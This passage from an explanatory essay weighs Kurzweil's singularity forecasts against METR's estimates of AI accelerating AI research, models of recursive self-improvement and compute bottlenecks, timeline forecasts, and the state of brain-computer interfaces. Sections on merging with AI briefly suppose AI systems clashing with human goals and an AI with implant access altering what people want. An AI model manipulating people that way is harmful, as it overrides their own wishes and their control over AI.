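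METR ruled out faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, and that other causes were more important in late 2025. An 80% share would mean that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help competitors. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic was more cautious in its own public report in August, saying that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from figures in the private version of that report, according to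 *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

Other evidence also points to a large effect on AI researchers' work. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this implies each researcher is more than twice as productive, though some of his colleagues disagree. The size of the effect depends on how much research relies on code. In a common economic formula, eight times as much code doubles research output if coding has a weight of one third (8^(1/3) = 2), but raises it only 1.7-fold if the weight is one quarter.

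Experiments would give better evidence, but they have become hard to run. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools. When METR tried to run another, many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR (2026) thought the tools were probably more helpful than in early 2025, but called its data very weak evidence of the size of the change.

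METR has since compared two AI models with each other instead. It gave researchers eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which came out four months later. According to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The study was a pilot with a single task, and making a program faster is the sort of easily checked work that AI does best.

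### When the loop would sustain itself

Kurzweil's thesis requires each gain to produce the next, so a one-time speed-up would not be enough. Suppose AI did all the research and the number of chips stayed fixed. Doubling the software's efficiency would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Whether progress then sped up would depend on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, but if r is below 1, each takes longer and the acceleration dies out.

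This condition is easier to meet than the one Kurzweil's equations set. In terms of φ, the exponent for how much existing technology helps research,

r = 1 / (1 − φ)

so r is above 1 whenever φ is above zero. Kurzweil needed a φ of 1, but here research effort grows in step with the technology. The φ of 0.8 for computer chips would give an r of 5, while the −2 for the whole US economy would give one third.

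Estimates of r for software fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (2024) puts r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and 1.4 for image recognition. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, consider values from 0.4 to 3.6 for AI, with a median of 1.2.

| r | φ | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Where the value comes from |
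|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −1.5 | 2.8 times as long | Davidson and Houlden, lowest |
| 0.8 | −0.25 | 1.2 times as long | Epoch AI, chess |
| 1.2 | 0.17 | 11% shorter | Davidson and Houlden, median |
| 1.4 | 0.29 | 18% shorter | Epoch AI, image recognition |
| 3.6 | 0.72 | 39% shorter | Davidson and Houlden, highest |

At the median estimate of r, the loop would sustain itself but speed up only gradually at first. If the first doubling took six months, the fifth would still take almost four months. Davidson and Houlden also expect r to fall as software approaches its limits. They give a 60% chance that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

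The main objection is that researchers need to run experiments, which use chips. If the number of chips is fixed, extra AI researchers may just wait in line for them. In a simple version, research effort is

R = L^α · C^(1−α)

where L is the labour of researchers, C is the computing power for experiments and α (alpha) is the weight on labour. With C fixed, doubling L no longer doubles R, and the loop sustains itself only if α is greater than 1/r. For an r of 1.4, labour would need a weight of more than 0.71.

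The bottleneck is tighter still if labour can't replace experiments at all. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how easily labour substitutes for computing power. In their first model, it substituted easily. In their second, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, it hardly substituted at all. Because the result depends on which model is used, the historical data don't settle the objection.

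The number of chips is still growing fast. METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, though it changed its mind several times during the assessment. But METR's figures don't show that the loop is sustaining itself. Globaia cites writers at the newsletter Scheme, who point out that a one-time jump, for example from one much bigger training run at Anthropic, would fit the data as well as a loop.

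### Where the extra work piles up

Outside AI companies, much of the gain disappears before it reaches a finished product. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). People didn't download correspondingly more software either. Releases rose less than coding activity because writing code is only one of the steps between an idea and a product that someone wants.

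The pattern is similar in science. For *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said on average that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that leaves time for about 21% more of the same work. But AI helps many of them come up with ideas faster than they can test them. 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while only 25% said it had shrunk.

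Waiting for experiments slows AI research less than most fields because AI experiments run on computers and often give a clear score. A biologist has to wait for cells to grow, no matter how quickly AI proposed the experiment. AI progress could therefore double in speed while most other technologies sped up only a little.

### The forecasts and 2029

METR's assessment has shifted some forecasts. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had at first run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their forecasts only slightly.

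By November, the group thought AI was speeding up its own development five months ahead of the scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

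These dates depend heavily on whether each gain in AI speeds up the next. If progress just continues at twice its old pace, 2027 will bring two years' worth of progress at that old pace. If each gain does speed up the next, the group's model predicts four or five years' worth. Scheme estimates that superintelligence will come around 2030 if the real speed-up is only 1.2 to 1.5 times. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also now expects it by 2030, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

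Broader panels expect a much longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The institute polled both groups in April and May, before METR's assessment and the autumn's proofs, so the medians may have changed since.

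Kurzweil's date of 2029 falls between the two groups' forecasts, so some well-informed people now think it is too late, though it once seemed far too early. His forecast is also more demanding than the institute's question, because it includes physical work.

The time horizon gives a rough idea of what is possible by then. If it keeps doubling every 129 days from 17 hours in April 2026, it will reach about 26,000 hours by the end of 2029, or 13 years of full-time work. At the older pace of one doubling every 196 days, it would reach about one year of full-time work. If the horizon on real work is 40 times shorter than on benchmarks, the gap Naam found, the 13 years become about four months. Lifland and his co-authors acknowledged in August that nobody knows what horizon AI would need to replace programmers, let alone other workers.

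AI could plausibly match skilled people by 2029, even at the slower pace, on tasks with a clear goal and a checkable result. For Kurzweil's full forecast to come true, AI would need much more progress in judgment and physical skill, which these trends barely measure. If he is right about the date, it will be partly because companies spent tens of billions of dollars to make up for slower progress in chips.

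## Proposals for joining human and machine minds

If AI overtakes people, Kurzweil expects them to keep up by merging with it. Proposals for merging range from sharing work with a desktop computer to replacing the brain entirely.

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described the loosest form in his 1960 paper *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. He had recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, such as by finding data and plotting graphs. He wanted computers to take over this work while people set the goals and judged the results. He expected the partnership to end eventually, with machines doing most of the thinking alone, and guessed that this might be 10 years away or 500.

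In his 1993 paper on the singularity, Vinge made a similar proposal, which he called intelligence amplification. He thought better interfaces with computers could make people superhumanly intelligent, and that this might be easier than building AI from nothing, since human intelligence already exists. One of his suggestions was to let human-computer teams enter chess tournaments.

These partnerships use the eyes, ears and hands. The other proposals go inside the head, or at least bypass the senses.

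| Proposal | What passes between brain and machine | What doesn't exist yet |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership through ordinary devices | Words, pictures and sounds | Nothing essential |
| Implanted electrodes | Electrical signals, mostly outward, from a small patch of brain | A link to most of the brain |
| Non-surgical interfaces | Blurred signals from large groups of neurons | A way to read single neurons through the skull |
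| Nanobots | Signals to and from billions of points throughout the brain | Nanobots that can sense and communicate |
| Gradual replacement of neurons | Every signal that the missing neurons would have exchanged with their neighbours | Artificial neurons that can take over in a living human brain |
| Copying a mind | A complete scan, made once and in one direction | A detailed enough scan of a human brain, and a working model made from it |

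Only about a hundred people have received implants, according to a rival company's founder quoted in *‘The pieces are finally in place’* (Constantin, 2026). Most of these implants turn the activity of nearby neurons into commands for a computer.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec proposed gradually replacing the brain with a computer. He imagined a robot surgeon that builds a computer model of a thin layer of the brain and lets the awake patient switch back and forth between the layer and the model. Once the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the layer and starts on the next, until the skull is empty. This would turn a person into a machine rather than link the two. Copying a mind wouldn't link them either, because the brain and its copy would share no thoughts after the scan.

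### Nanobots in the capillaries

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil proposes keeping the brain and adding to it with billions of robots the size of blood cells or smaller, which people would inject or swallow. The robots would settle in the brain's capillaries, detect and trigger the firing of nearby neurons, and communicate wirelessly with one another and with outside computers. For virtual reality, they would block signals from the senses and substitute others. To extend the mind, they would create new connections between neurons, or between neurons and artificial circuits.

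Kurzweil wrote that the only remaining obstacles were the size and cost of nanobots, and that existing trends would solve both by about 2030. He later suggested making them from strands of DNA, as Miles reports in *In The 2030s, Nanobots In Our Brains Will Make Us ‘Godlike’*. In an extract from his writing in Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, he expects people to connect the top layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in reasoning and language, to a synthetic neocortex in the cloud.

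The closest thing so far to the nanobots in Kurzweil's proposal comes from a team at MIT. *A nonsurgical brain implant enabled through a cell–electronics hybrid for focal neuromodulation* (Yadav, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes discs 10 micrometres wide and 0.2 micrometres thick that turn light into electricity. The team attached the discs to monocytes, immune cells that can cross from the blood into the brain, and injected these hybrids into the veins of mice.

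About 14,000 of 2 million discs (0.7%) reached the brain. At that rate, getting a billion there would take about 140 billion monocytes, dozens of times as many as circulate in a person's blood. The team hopes to improve the rate by altering the cells or the route of injection.

The monocytes went to a spot that the researchers had inflamed with a bacterial toxin. The team found no discs in the brains of mice without the inflammation. Kurzweil's nanobots would have to spread through healthy tissue, where there is no inflammation to attract monocytes. They would also have to stay in the capillaries, which are so narrow that red blood cells pass through in single file. A robot as big as a blood cell would block the vessel, so the nanobots would need to be much smaller.

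The discs can stimulate neurons but can't detect their activity, which the team leaves to future work. In mice given pulses of infrared light, about three times as many cells near the discs became active as in mice that had discs but no light. The effect faded within a few tens of micrometres, so the stimulation is far more precise than using magnets from outside the brain.

**Power.** Each disc collected about half a nanowatt through a mouse's brain and skull, at an efficiency of 0.18%. Powering a billion discs at once this way would require roughly 270 watts of light to fall on them, and nearly all of it would turn into heat, whereas the human brain runs on about 20 watts. Operating the discs in turn would help. Shrinking them would make the problem worse, because a disc one tenth as wide catches only a hundredth of the light.

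**Communication.** Light triggers the discs to fire, but they send no signal back. The team made two versions that respond to different colours, so two groups can be controlled separately, but not billions of individual discs. Half a nanowatt is also about one two-millionth of the power a Bluetooth earphone typically uses to transmit.

Kurzweil adds that people could direct the nanobots to leave. The discs have no way to leave, and when the researchers placed some directly in mouse brains, the number of discs hadn't fallen after six months.

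Engineers have therefore come closest to solving the problem of size, but they still have no device this small that can record neural activity, transmit the data and respond to individual instructions.

Other researchers use particles without electronics. Each particle has a magnetic core that changes shape in a magnetic field and a shell that turns the strain into an electric field. *Nonresonant powering of injectable nanoelectrodes enables wireless deep brain stimulation* (Kozielski, Jahanshahi and colleagues) reports using such particles to stimulate neurons deep in the brains of freely moving mice. *A Multi‐Scale Computational Framework for Evaluating Wireless Neuromodulation Feasibility via Magnetoelectric Nanoparticles* (Bonato, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to predict fields strong enough to affect neurons across most of a piece of brain tissue, though the team hasn't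 yet tested this in tissue.

Reading neurons with these particles is much harder. Zhang, Shotbolt and colleagues, who are developing the technology, write in *Magnetoelectric Nanoparticle‐Based Wireless Brain–Computer Interface* (2026) that recording "remains largely theoretical". Salts in the fluid around a neuron normally screen out electric fields within about a nanometre, so a particle has to sit on the cell's surface. A particle inside a capillary would be too far away, because the capillary wall is hundreds of nanometres thick. They calculate that 100 million well-placed particles could make the activity of one cubic millimetre of brain detectable from outside the head. That would be a real advance, but a cubic millimetre contains tens of thousands of neurons.

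### Merge Labs and Subsense

Two companies are trying to reach much of the brain without electrodes. One of them, Merge Labs, was co-founded by Sam Altman and launched in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI and other investors. On its hiring page, the company says it wants to connect with neurons "using molecules instead of electrodes".

Merge Labs' founders explained the idea in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*. Electrodes reach only a few millimetres into the brain and detect only nearby neurons. Ultrasound can reach many centimetres and distinguish points about a tenth of a millimetre apart, but it picks up neural activity poorly. The company therefore wants to put proteins into neurons that would make their activity clearer on ultrasound. Even then, a cube of brain a tenth of a millimetre wide contains dozens of neurons, so the signal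 might still be an average of their activity.

The founders haven't said how they would get the proteins into the brain. Core Memory presumes they would use gene therapy, but says no current therapy could spread widely enough and a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The first device might sit on the membrane around the brain, which would still mean opening the skull. Co-founder Alex Blania expects the work to take "many years". In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI says AI will help by working out what a person intends from limited and noisy signals.

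A smaller rival, Bridge Neurotech, plans to read the brain with ultrasound through the skull, without added proteins. Its method tracks blood flow, which changes a second or so after neurons fire, so it would be too slow to follow a train of thought closely. Constantin reports that the company is enrolling both healthy adults and people with a plastic implant in place of part of the skull for its first human study. Bone weakens and distorts ultrasound much more than these plastics do.

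Subsense's plan is closer to Kurzweil's. People would inhale nanoparticles through the nose, and a cap would use them to read and stimulate neurons. Santa Cruz Works' *Subsense and the Quest to Read the Brain Without Surgery* describes two kinds of particle, one for reading neurons with light and one for stimulating them with magnetic fields. There is some evidence that particles can reach the brain this way. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes an experiment in which Hong and colleagues gave rats iron oxide particles through the nose and used magnets to guide the particles into the brain. The particles strengthened the effect of magnetic stimulation from outside the head, but they didn't read neurons.

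Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense in September 2026. In its announcement, Subsense (2026) quoted his old prediction that nanobots would be a big improvement on surgical implants, but said that the company "remains preclinical". Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that it has raised $27 million, has experimented on mice, and showed visitors a non-working mock-up of the cap. In 2025 the company told MedicalExpo that it hoped to read and stimulate neural signals in mice by the end of 2026. It is aiming for clinical pilots between 2027 and 2029, according to The Rundown's *Ray Kurzweil joins Subsense’s push for a brain interface*.

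Subsense's particles have no processors or transmitters, so they aren't robots. The cap and its software would do all the work that Kurzweil gave to the nanobots. This makes the particles much easier to build than nanobots, but the cap would have to pick out their faint signals from outside the skull.

### Joining AI to keep up with it

Supporters of a merger mainly argue that people will need one to keep up with AI or to keep control of it. Musk co-founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016 partly for this reason. In 2019 he said that even friendly AI would leave people behind, but that a fast enough link to the brain would let them "go along for the ride". In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, as quoted on Goodreads, Kurzweil likewise writes that a link to the cloud would make AI an extension of ourselves instead of a competitor.

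In *The Merge* (2017), Sam Altman argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet are bound to clash, so a merger is "probably our best-case scenario". He defined a merger loosely enough to include becoming close friends with a chatbot.

But connecting a user's mind to an AI system doesn't give the two the same goals, so a faster link wouldn't resolve a conflict between them. If engineers could make the system share its user's goals, there would be no conflict to prevent, even if the two communicated by keyboard. People could also fight over who gets to merge. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, expects billionaires to keep the technology for themselves.

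There is a case for keeping up with AI even without conflict. Typing and reading are slow, and Kurzweil says phones limit how well people can use AI. A direct link could remove that delay, but the brain would still be slow. Kurzweil estimates that electronic circuits are more than ten million times faster than neurons. If a person's thinking takes up 5% of the time a job requires, even an infinitely fast machine can't make the job more than twenty times faster, a limit that a rival AI system working alone wouldn't have.

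One reply is that people don't need to take part in every step. A company's owners can set its goals without doing its work, and people could direct AI the same way. I think this is right about control, but it weakens the case for an implant, because owners mostly manage by talking and reading reports.

Kurzweil replies that the machine part would count as human too. He expects intelligence to expand a millionfold by 2045, which would leave the original brain supplying about a millionth of the total. The merged mind would keep up with AI, but whether the person's own wishes still guided it would depend on how engineers had built the machine part.

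### Whether people improve on AI alone

Existing teams of people and computers give some idea of what people would add to a combined mind. Chess players tried Vinge's suggestion of such teams, and in 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a tournament against grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were better at deciding which program to consult and when. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing.

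In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The result depended on whether people or AI were better at the task. In one experiment, people identified birds in pictures with 81% accuracy and AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, AI spotted fake hotel reviews 73% of the time and people 55%, but together they reached only 69%, because people sometimes overruled the AI when it was right.

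A trial with 50 doctors in the same year had a similar result. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnoses, against 74% for those who couldn't, while GPT-4 alone scored about 90%.

These experiments used older models, and pairs did better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions. People still have plenty to add in everyday work, where Hong found that none of the latest models met the standard expected of an employee. But as AI gets better than people at more tasks, the hotel-review pattern should become more common. A brain link wouldn't obviously prevent it. The people in these experiments had the AI's answer but misjudged when to trust it, and getting it faster wouldn't have improved their judgment.

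### Access in both directions

A link that can write to the brain could also give AI control over people. Kurzweil's nanobots would be able to replace what a person sees and hears, stop their limbs from moving and trigger emotions. An AI system or a hacker with access to them could change what the person wanted, which would defeat the purpose of merging to stay in control.

Altman suggests that this has already begun, because phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. That makes the danger less new but doesn't reduce it. People can put a phone down and usually know that they are looking at one, but they might not be able to tell a desire that came through an implant from their own.

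A safer design would only read from the brain. It would let people give instructions to an AI faster, but they would still have to learn what the AI was doing through their eyes and ears. Kurzweil's extended neocortex would require signals to travel both to and from the brain.

### AI may arrive first

The timing is also a problem, even on Kurzweil's schedule. According to the publisher's summary of Kurzweil's latest book, AI will pass human intelligence by the end of this decade and become superintelligent during the 2030s, and people will be able to connect their brains directly to it by 2045. The book itself puts the first links to the cloud in the 2030s. In either case, people would spend years alongside AI more capable than they are before they could join it. If the AI Futures Project is right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, one could exist before Subsense has treated its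 first patient.

AI could bring interfaces sooner by speeding up research, as OpenAI hopes. It can design proteins and interpret brain signals quickly, but doctors would still have to implant the devices and watch for harm over several years. The Hyperdimensional newsletter essay *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that people will need some fusion with machines to keep their grasp on the world. Governments or companies could allow time for this by slowing AI down, but that would itself require control over AI.

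If superhuman AI designs the interface, people will have to trust that AI before they let the interface into their brains. They would need another way to make AI safe first, so they couldn't rely on the merger to keep them in control during the most dangerous years. Blania's reason for building an interface doesn't have this problem. He told Core Memory that he wants people to be more creative and understand things better, goals that would be worthwhile even if AI were already safe.

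## Brain–computer interfaces: how much gets through and how fast that grows

Engineers have built brain–computer interfaces (BCIs) mostly for people who can't move or speak, for whom even a slow link can be worth brain surgery. To help a healthy person keep up with AI, a BCI would have to carry information faster than the eyes, ears, hands and voice already do.

### From neuron to computer

When a neuron fires, the voltage around it changes for about a thousandth of a second, and a nearby electrode records this as a spike. Spikes weaken with distance, and each electrode records a mixture from several neurons (Musacchio, 2026, *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*). A single neuron's spikes also tend to appear on several neighbouring electrodes, so software can compare the recordings to work out which spikes came from which cell.

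Many BCIs skip this sorting. The speech BCI that Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford University tested in 2023 simply measured the spiking at each electrode every 20 milliseconds. Its user had ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. She could no longer speak intelligibly, but her brain still produced the commands for moving her mouth. She tried to say sentences shown on a screen, and the team used the recordings to train a neural network to estimate which speech sound she was attempting. A language model then chose the most likely words. To move a cursor, a network only has to estimate its direction and speed.

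The language model can correct many mistakes because English is predictable, so the error rate depends partly on what the person says and would be much higher for random words.

### Where the electrodes sit

| Device | Position | Surgery | Electrodes | What they record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink's N1 | Threads inside the cortex | A robot inserts the threads through a hole in the skull | 1,024 | Spikes from single neurons or small groups |
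| Speech array tested in San Francisco | On the surface of the cortex | Surgeons open the skull but don't pierce the brain | 253 | Combined activity of thousands of neurons |
| Synchron's first Stentrode | A mesh in a vein beside the cortex | Doctors thread it up through the neck | 16 | Combined activity, blurred by the vessel wall |

Brain implants that require gentler surgery record less detailed signals. The Stentrode, a mesh placed in a vein, picks up useful signals up to 233 hertz on average, and this stayed stable for a year, according to Huxiu's Chinese news report *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026). Most of the energy in a neuron's spike lies above about 300 hertz, so the mesh can't pick out single neurons. It also can't reach areas without a suitable vein. Huxiu doubts that better AI can make up for either problem.

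Threads record more detail, but they displace tissue and can move. Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant in January 2024. Within weeks, about 85% of the threads had slipped out of place. Neuralink changed its software to get more from the remaining electrodes, and Arbaugh's cursor control became better than before.

Nobody can yet say which of the three designs is safest. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) reviewed them all and found that the patient groups were small and sometimes overlapped, and that long-term monitoring was incomplete.

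### Speech and cursor control

Speech has improved the most. After Willett's study, Edward Chang's team in San Francisco reported results from a woman who had lost her speech to a stroke. A team at the University of California, Davis, then worked with Casey Harrell, a man with ALS who has 256 electrodes in his cortex.

| Study | Participants | Vocabulary (words) | Speed (words a minute) | Words decoded wrongly |
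|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 | 1 | 125,000 | 62 | 24% |
| San Francisco, 2023 | 1 | 1,024 | 78 | 25% |
| Davis, 2024 | 1 (Harrell) | 125,000 | 32 | 2.5% |
| Davis, 2025 | 1 (Harrell) | 125,000 | 56 | under 1% |
| Stanford, inner speech, 2025 | 4 | 125,000 | – | 26–54% |

Harrell's error rates come from tests in which he tried to say sentences shown on a screen. In everyday use, he rated 92% of his sentences as at least mostly correct. By 2025 he had used the BCI for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years and had kept a full-time job. Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026) reports that he can now talk for twelve hours at a stretch. He speaks at 56 words a minute, about a third of normal conversational speed.

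Text also loses tone of voice. In 2025, the Davis team turned Harrell's brain activity directly into sound with a delay of about a fortieth of a second, so he could stress a word or ask a question. Listeners understood about 60% of the words, against 4% when he spoke without the BCI. In September 2026, Paradromics, a company whose implant also goes into the cortex, announced that its first participant had used the implant to talk with her grandchildren on the phone.

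These systems require people to try to speak, which can be tiring. In the inner-speech study, participants only imagined saying the words. The decoder got between 14% and 33% of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary, and the error rate was much higher with the full vocabulary. It could also pick up words people hadn't meant to share, such as numbers they were counting silently. The researchers therefore added a mental password, which the system recognised more than 98% of the time.

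For cursors, researchers usually ask people to click on targets in a grid and calculate

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) / seconds

where N is the number of possible targets. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. On a grid of 30 by 30, each correct click is worth 9.8 bits. The best implanted BCI managed about 4 bits per second as of 2018, according to *Recovering Motor Activation with Chronic Peripheral Nerve Computer Interface*. Arbaugh reached 8 in 2024, by Neuralink's count, while the company's engineers got about 10 with an ordinary mouse. The rate had doubled in about six years, but after one more doubling it would be well above what healthy people achieve by hand.

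### Trials and approval

On 25 November 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved its first pivotal trial, the kind of study a company normally needs before it can apply to sell an implant. The FDA has not approved the implant itself, as Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. Neuralink said it had worked with more than 30 participants. Basenor's *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials* reported 26 in June.

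Synchron had hoped to win the first FDA approval for a brain–computer interface. In June, Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026) reported that the company was preparing its own pivotal trial. But on 12 November Synchron paused enrolment in a trial of its second-generation device because of a problem with the lead that connects the mesh to the electronics. It said it had found no safety problem and the FDA hadn't ordered the pause. According to Huxiu, ten people received the first-generation device in two earlier trials, and one of them has used it for more than five years.

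No company can yet sell a long-term implant of this kind in the United States. The FDA has cleared a surface array from Precision Neuroscience, but it can stay implanted for no more than 30 days.

### How fast recording improves

If Kurzweil's law applies to all technology, it should apply to the devices the merger depends on. In 2011, the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording collected 56 studies from about five decades and found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled every 7.4 years. They predicted recordings of about 1,000 neurons within 15 years. Musacchio finds that this prediction has largely come true, at least in animals.

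Growth may have sped up since. The neuroscience blog post *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (xcorr, 2021) fitted a double exponential to electrode recordings, which matched the data better than a constant growth rate and gave a current doubling time of 3.6 years. Stevenson redid the analysis with different assumptions and got 4.5 to 5.6 years. For recordings made with light instead of electrodes, the post estimated a doubling time of just under two years.

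This supports Kurzweil's stronger claim, that growth rates themselves rise, better than most records for other technologies do. But the size of the speed-up depends on the method. The blogger's model gives more weight to the largest recordings, which are mostly recent. Its margin of error of 0.1 years is implausibly small because the model assumes that studies with an expected count of 1,000 neurons will differ by only about 3%, while counts from laboratories using different equipment differ by far more. Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording* still gives a doubling time of about seven years for the whole period.

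Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that the amount of information researchers can record, based on the number of neurons and the sampling rate, has grown about 100-fold since 2008, doubling about every two and a half years. Much of this growth came from imaging. Over the same period, the number of neurons recorded with electrodes rose from a few hundred to several thousand, while the number recorded with imaging rose from a few thousand to about a million in mice.

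The neocortex, which Kurzweil wants to connect to the cloud, has about 16 billion neurons. Recording all of them would take about 24 doublings from 1,000 channels, even if each channel recorded a different neuron.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Year of reaching 16 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4 years | Stevenson and Kording, 2011 | 2203 |
| 5 years | Middle of Stevenson's later range | 2146 |
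| 3.6 years | Double-exponential fit, with no further speed-up | 2112 |
| 2 years | Imaging, mostly in animals | 2074 |
| 1 year | No record so far | 2050 |

For electrodes to record all of the roughly 16 billion neurons in the human cortex by 2045, the number recorded would have to double every nine or ten months. Even if growth keeps accelerating as the blogger's fit implies, electrodes would record only about a million neurons by then, or one in 16,000.

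Electrode counts in human implants have grown no faster. The first participant in the BrainGate trials received about 100 electrodes in 2004, and Arbaugh received 1,024 in 2024, a doubling about every six years. In June 2025, Neuralink presented a plan to increase from about 1,000 channels to more than 25,000 by 2028. That would be a doubling every eight months, fast enough to meet the 2045 forecast if the company could sustain it for two decades.

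Brain tissue makes this growth hard to sustain. Neuralink's threads carry 16 electrodes each, so a billion electrodes would need more than 60 million threads. Optical imaging avoids wires, but light scatters in the brain, and researchers usually have to genetically alter neurons so that they glow when active. Zanichelli and colleagues think physical limits may eventually cap the number of neurons anyone can record at once. Merge Labs and Subsense hope to avoid these limits by doing without electrodes, but neither has shown it can read single neurons in people.

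Kurzweil could reply that a useful link doesn't need every neuron. Neurons often act together, so a small sample can reveal a lot about the rest. Software has also improved faster than electrodes. Harrell's implant had only twice as many electrodes in the speech area as the one in Willett's study, but within a year the error rate had fallen about tenfold, helped by better decoding and more training data.

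Stevenson and Kording tested how well they could predict one neuron's spikes from the activity of others, and accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number recorded. Going from 100 neurons to 200 helped about as much as going from 200 to 400. If that holds, exponential growth in the number of neurons recorded brings only steady gains in accuracy, which weakens the argument for accelerating returns. They expected even these gains to shrink once recordings captured most of a neuron's inputs.

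### Ten bits per second

A wider link might not make people communicate much faster if the brain itself is the bottleneck. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that human behaviour runs at only about 10 bits per second. They count only differences that matter to the task. A fast typist produces two words a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit:

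2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

A typist makes many other movements, such as pressing a key slightly harder, but these don't change the text. Typists also slow down a lot when they have to copy random letters, so the way English is written doesn't fully explain the low figure.

People take in information about as slowly as they produce it, so slow fingers can't be the whole explanation either. Competitors who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded study it first, and one record-holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits, or about 12 bits per second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards took in 18 bits per second.

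Some of Zheng and Meister's other figures are higher, including 39 bits per second for speech and up to 50 for recognising objects, so the limit is better given as a range of roughly 5 to 50 bits per second. Even 50 bits per second is tiny compared with what the senses collect. The colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second.

Zheng and Meister criticise what they call the "Musk illusion". Musk says people have a bandwidth problem because their fingers are too slow. Zheng and Meister reply that people feel their inner life is richer than anything they can express because they could choose any of about a thousand actions in the next second, even though they can carry out only one. They predict that Musk would communicate through a brain implant at about 10 bits per second, so he could use a telephone instead.

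If they are right, Kurzweil's complaint about phones has some merit, but a faster link wouldn't help much. People type on a phone at about 36 words a minute, or 3 bits per second. A perfect link would make that about three times faster, or 10 bits per second, but so would dictation. By the same count, Harrell's BCI carries almost 5 bits per second. Over an eight-hour day, 10 bits per second amounts to about 58,000 words, more than most people need to send to a computer.

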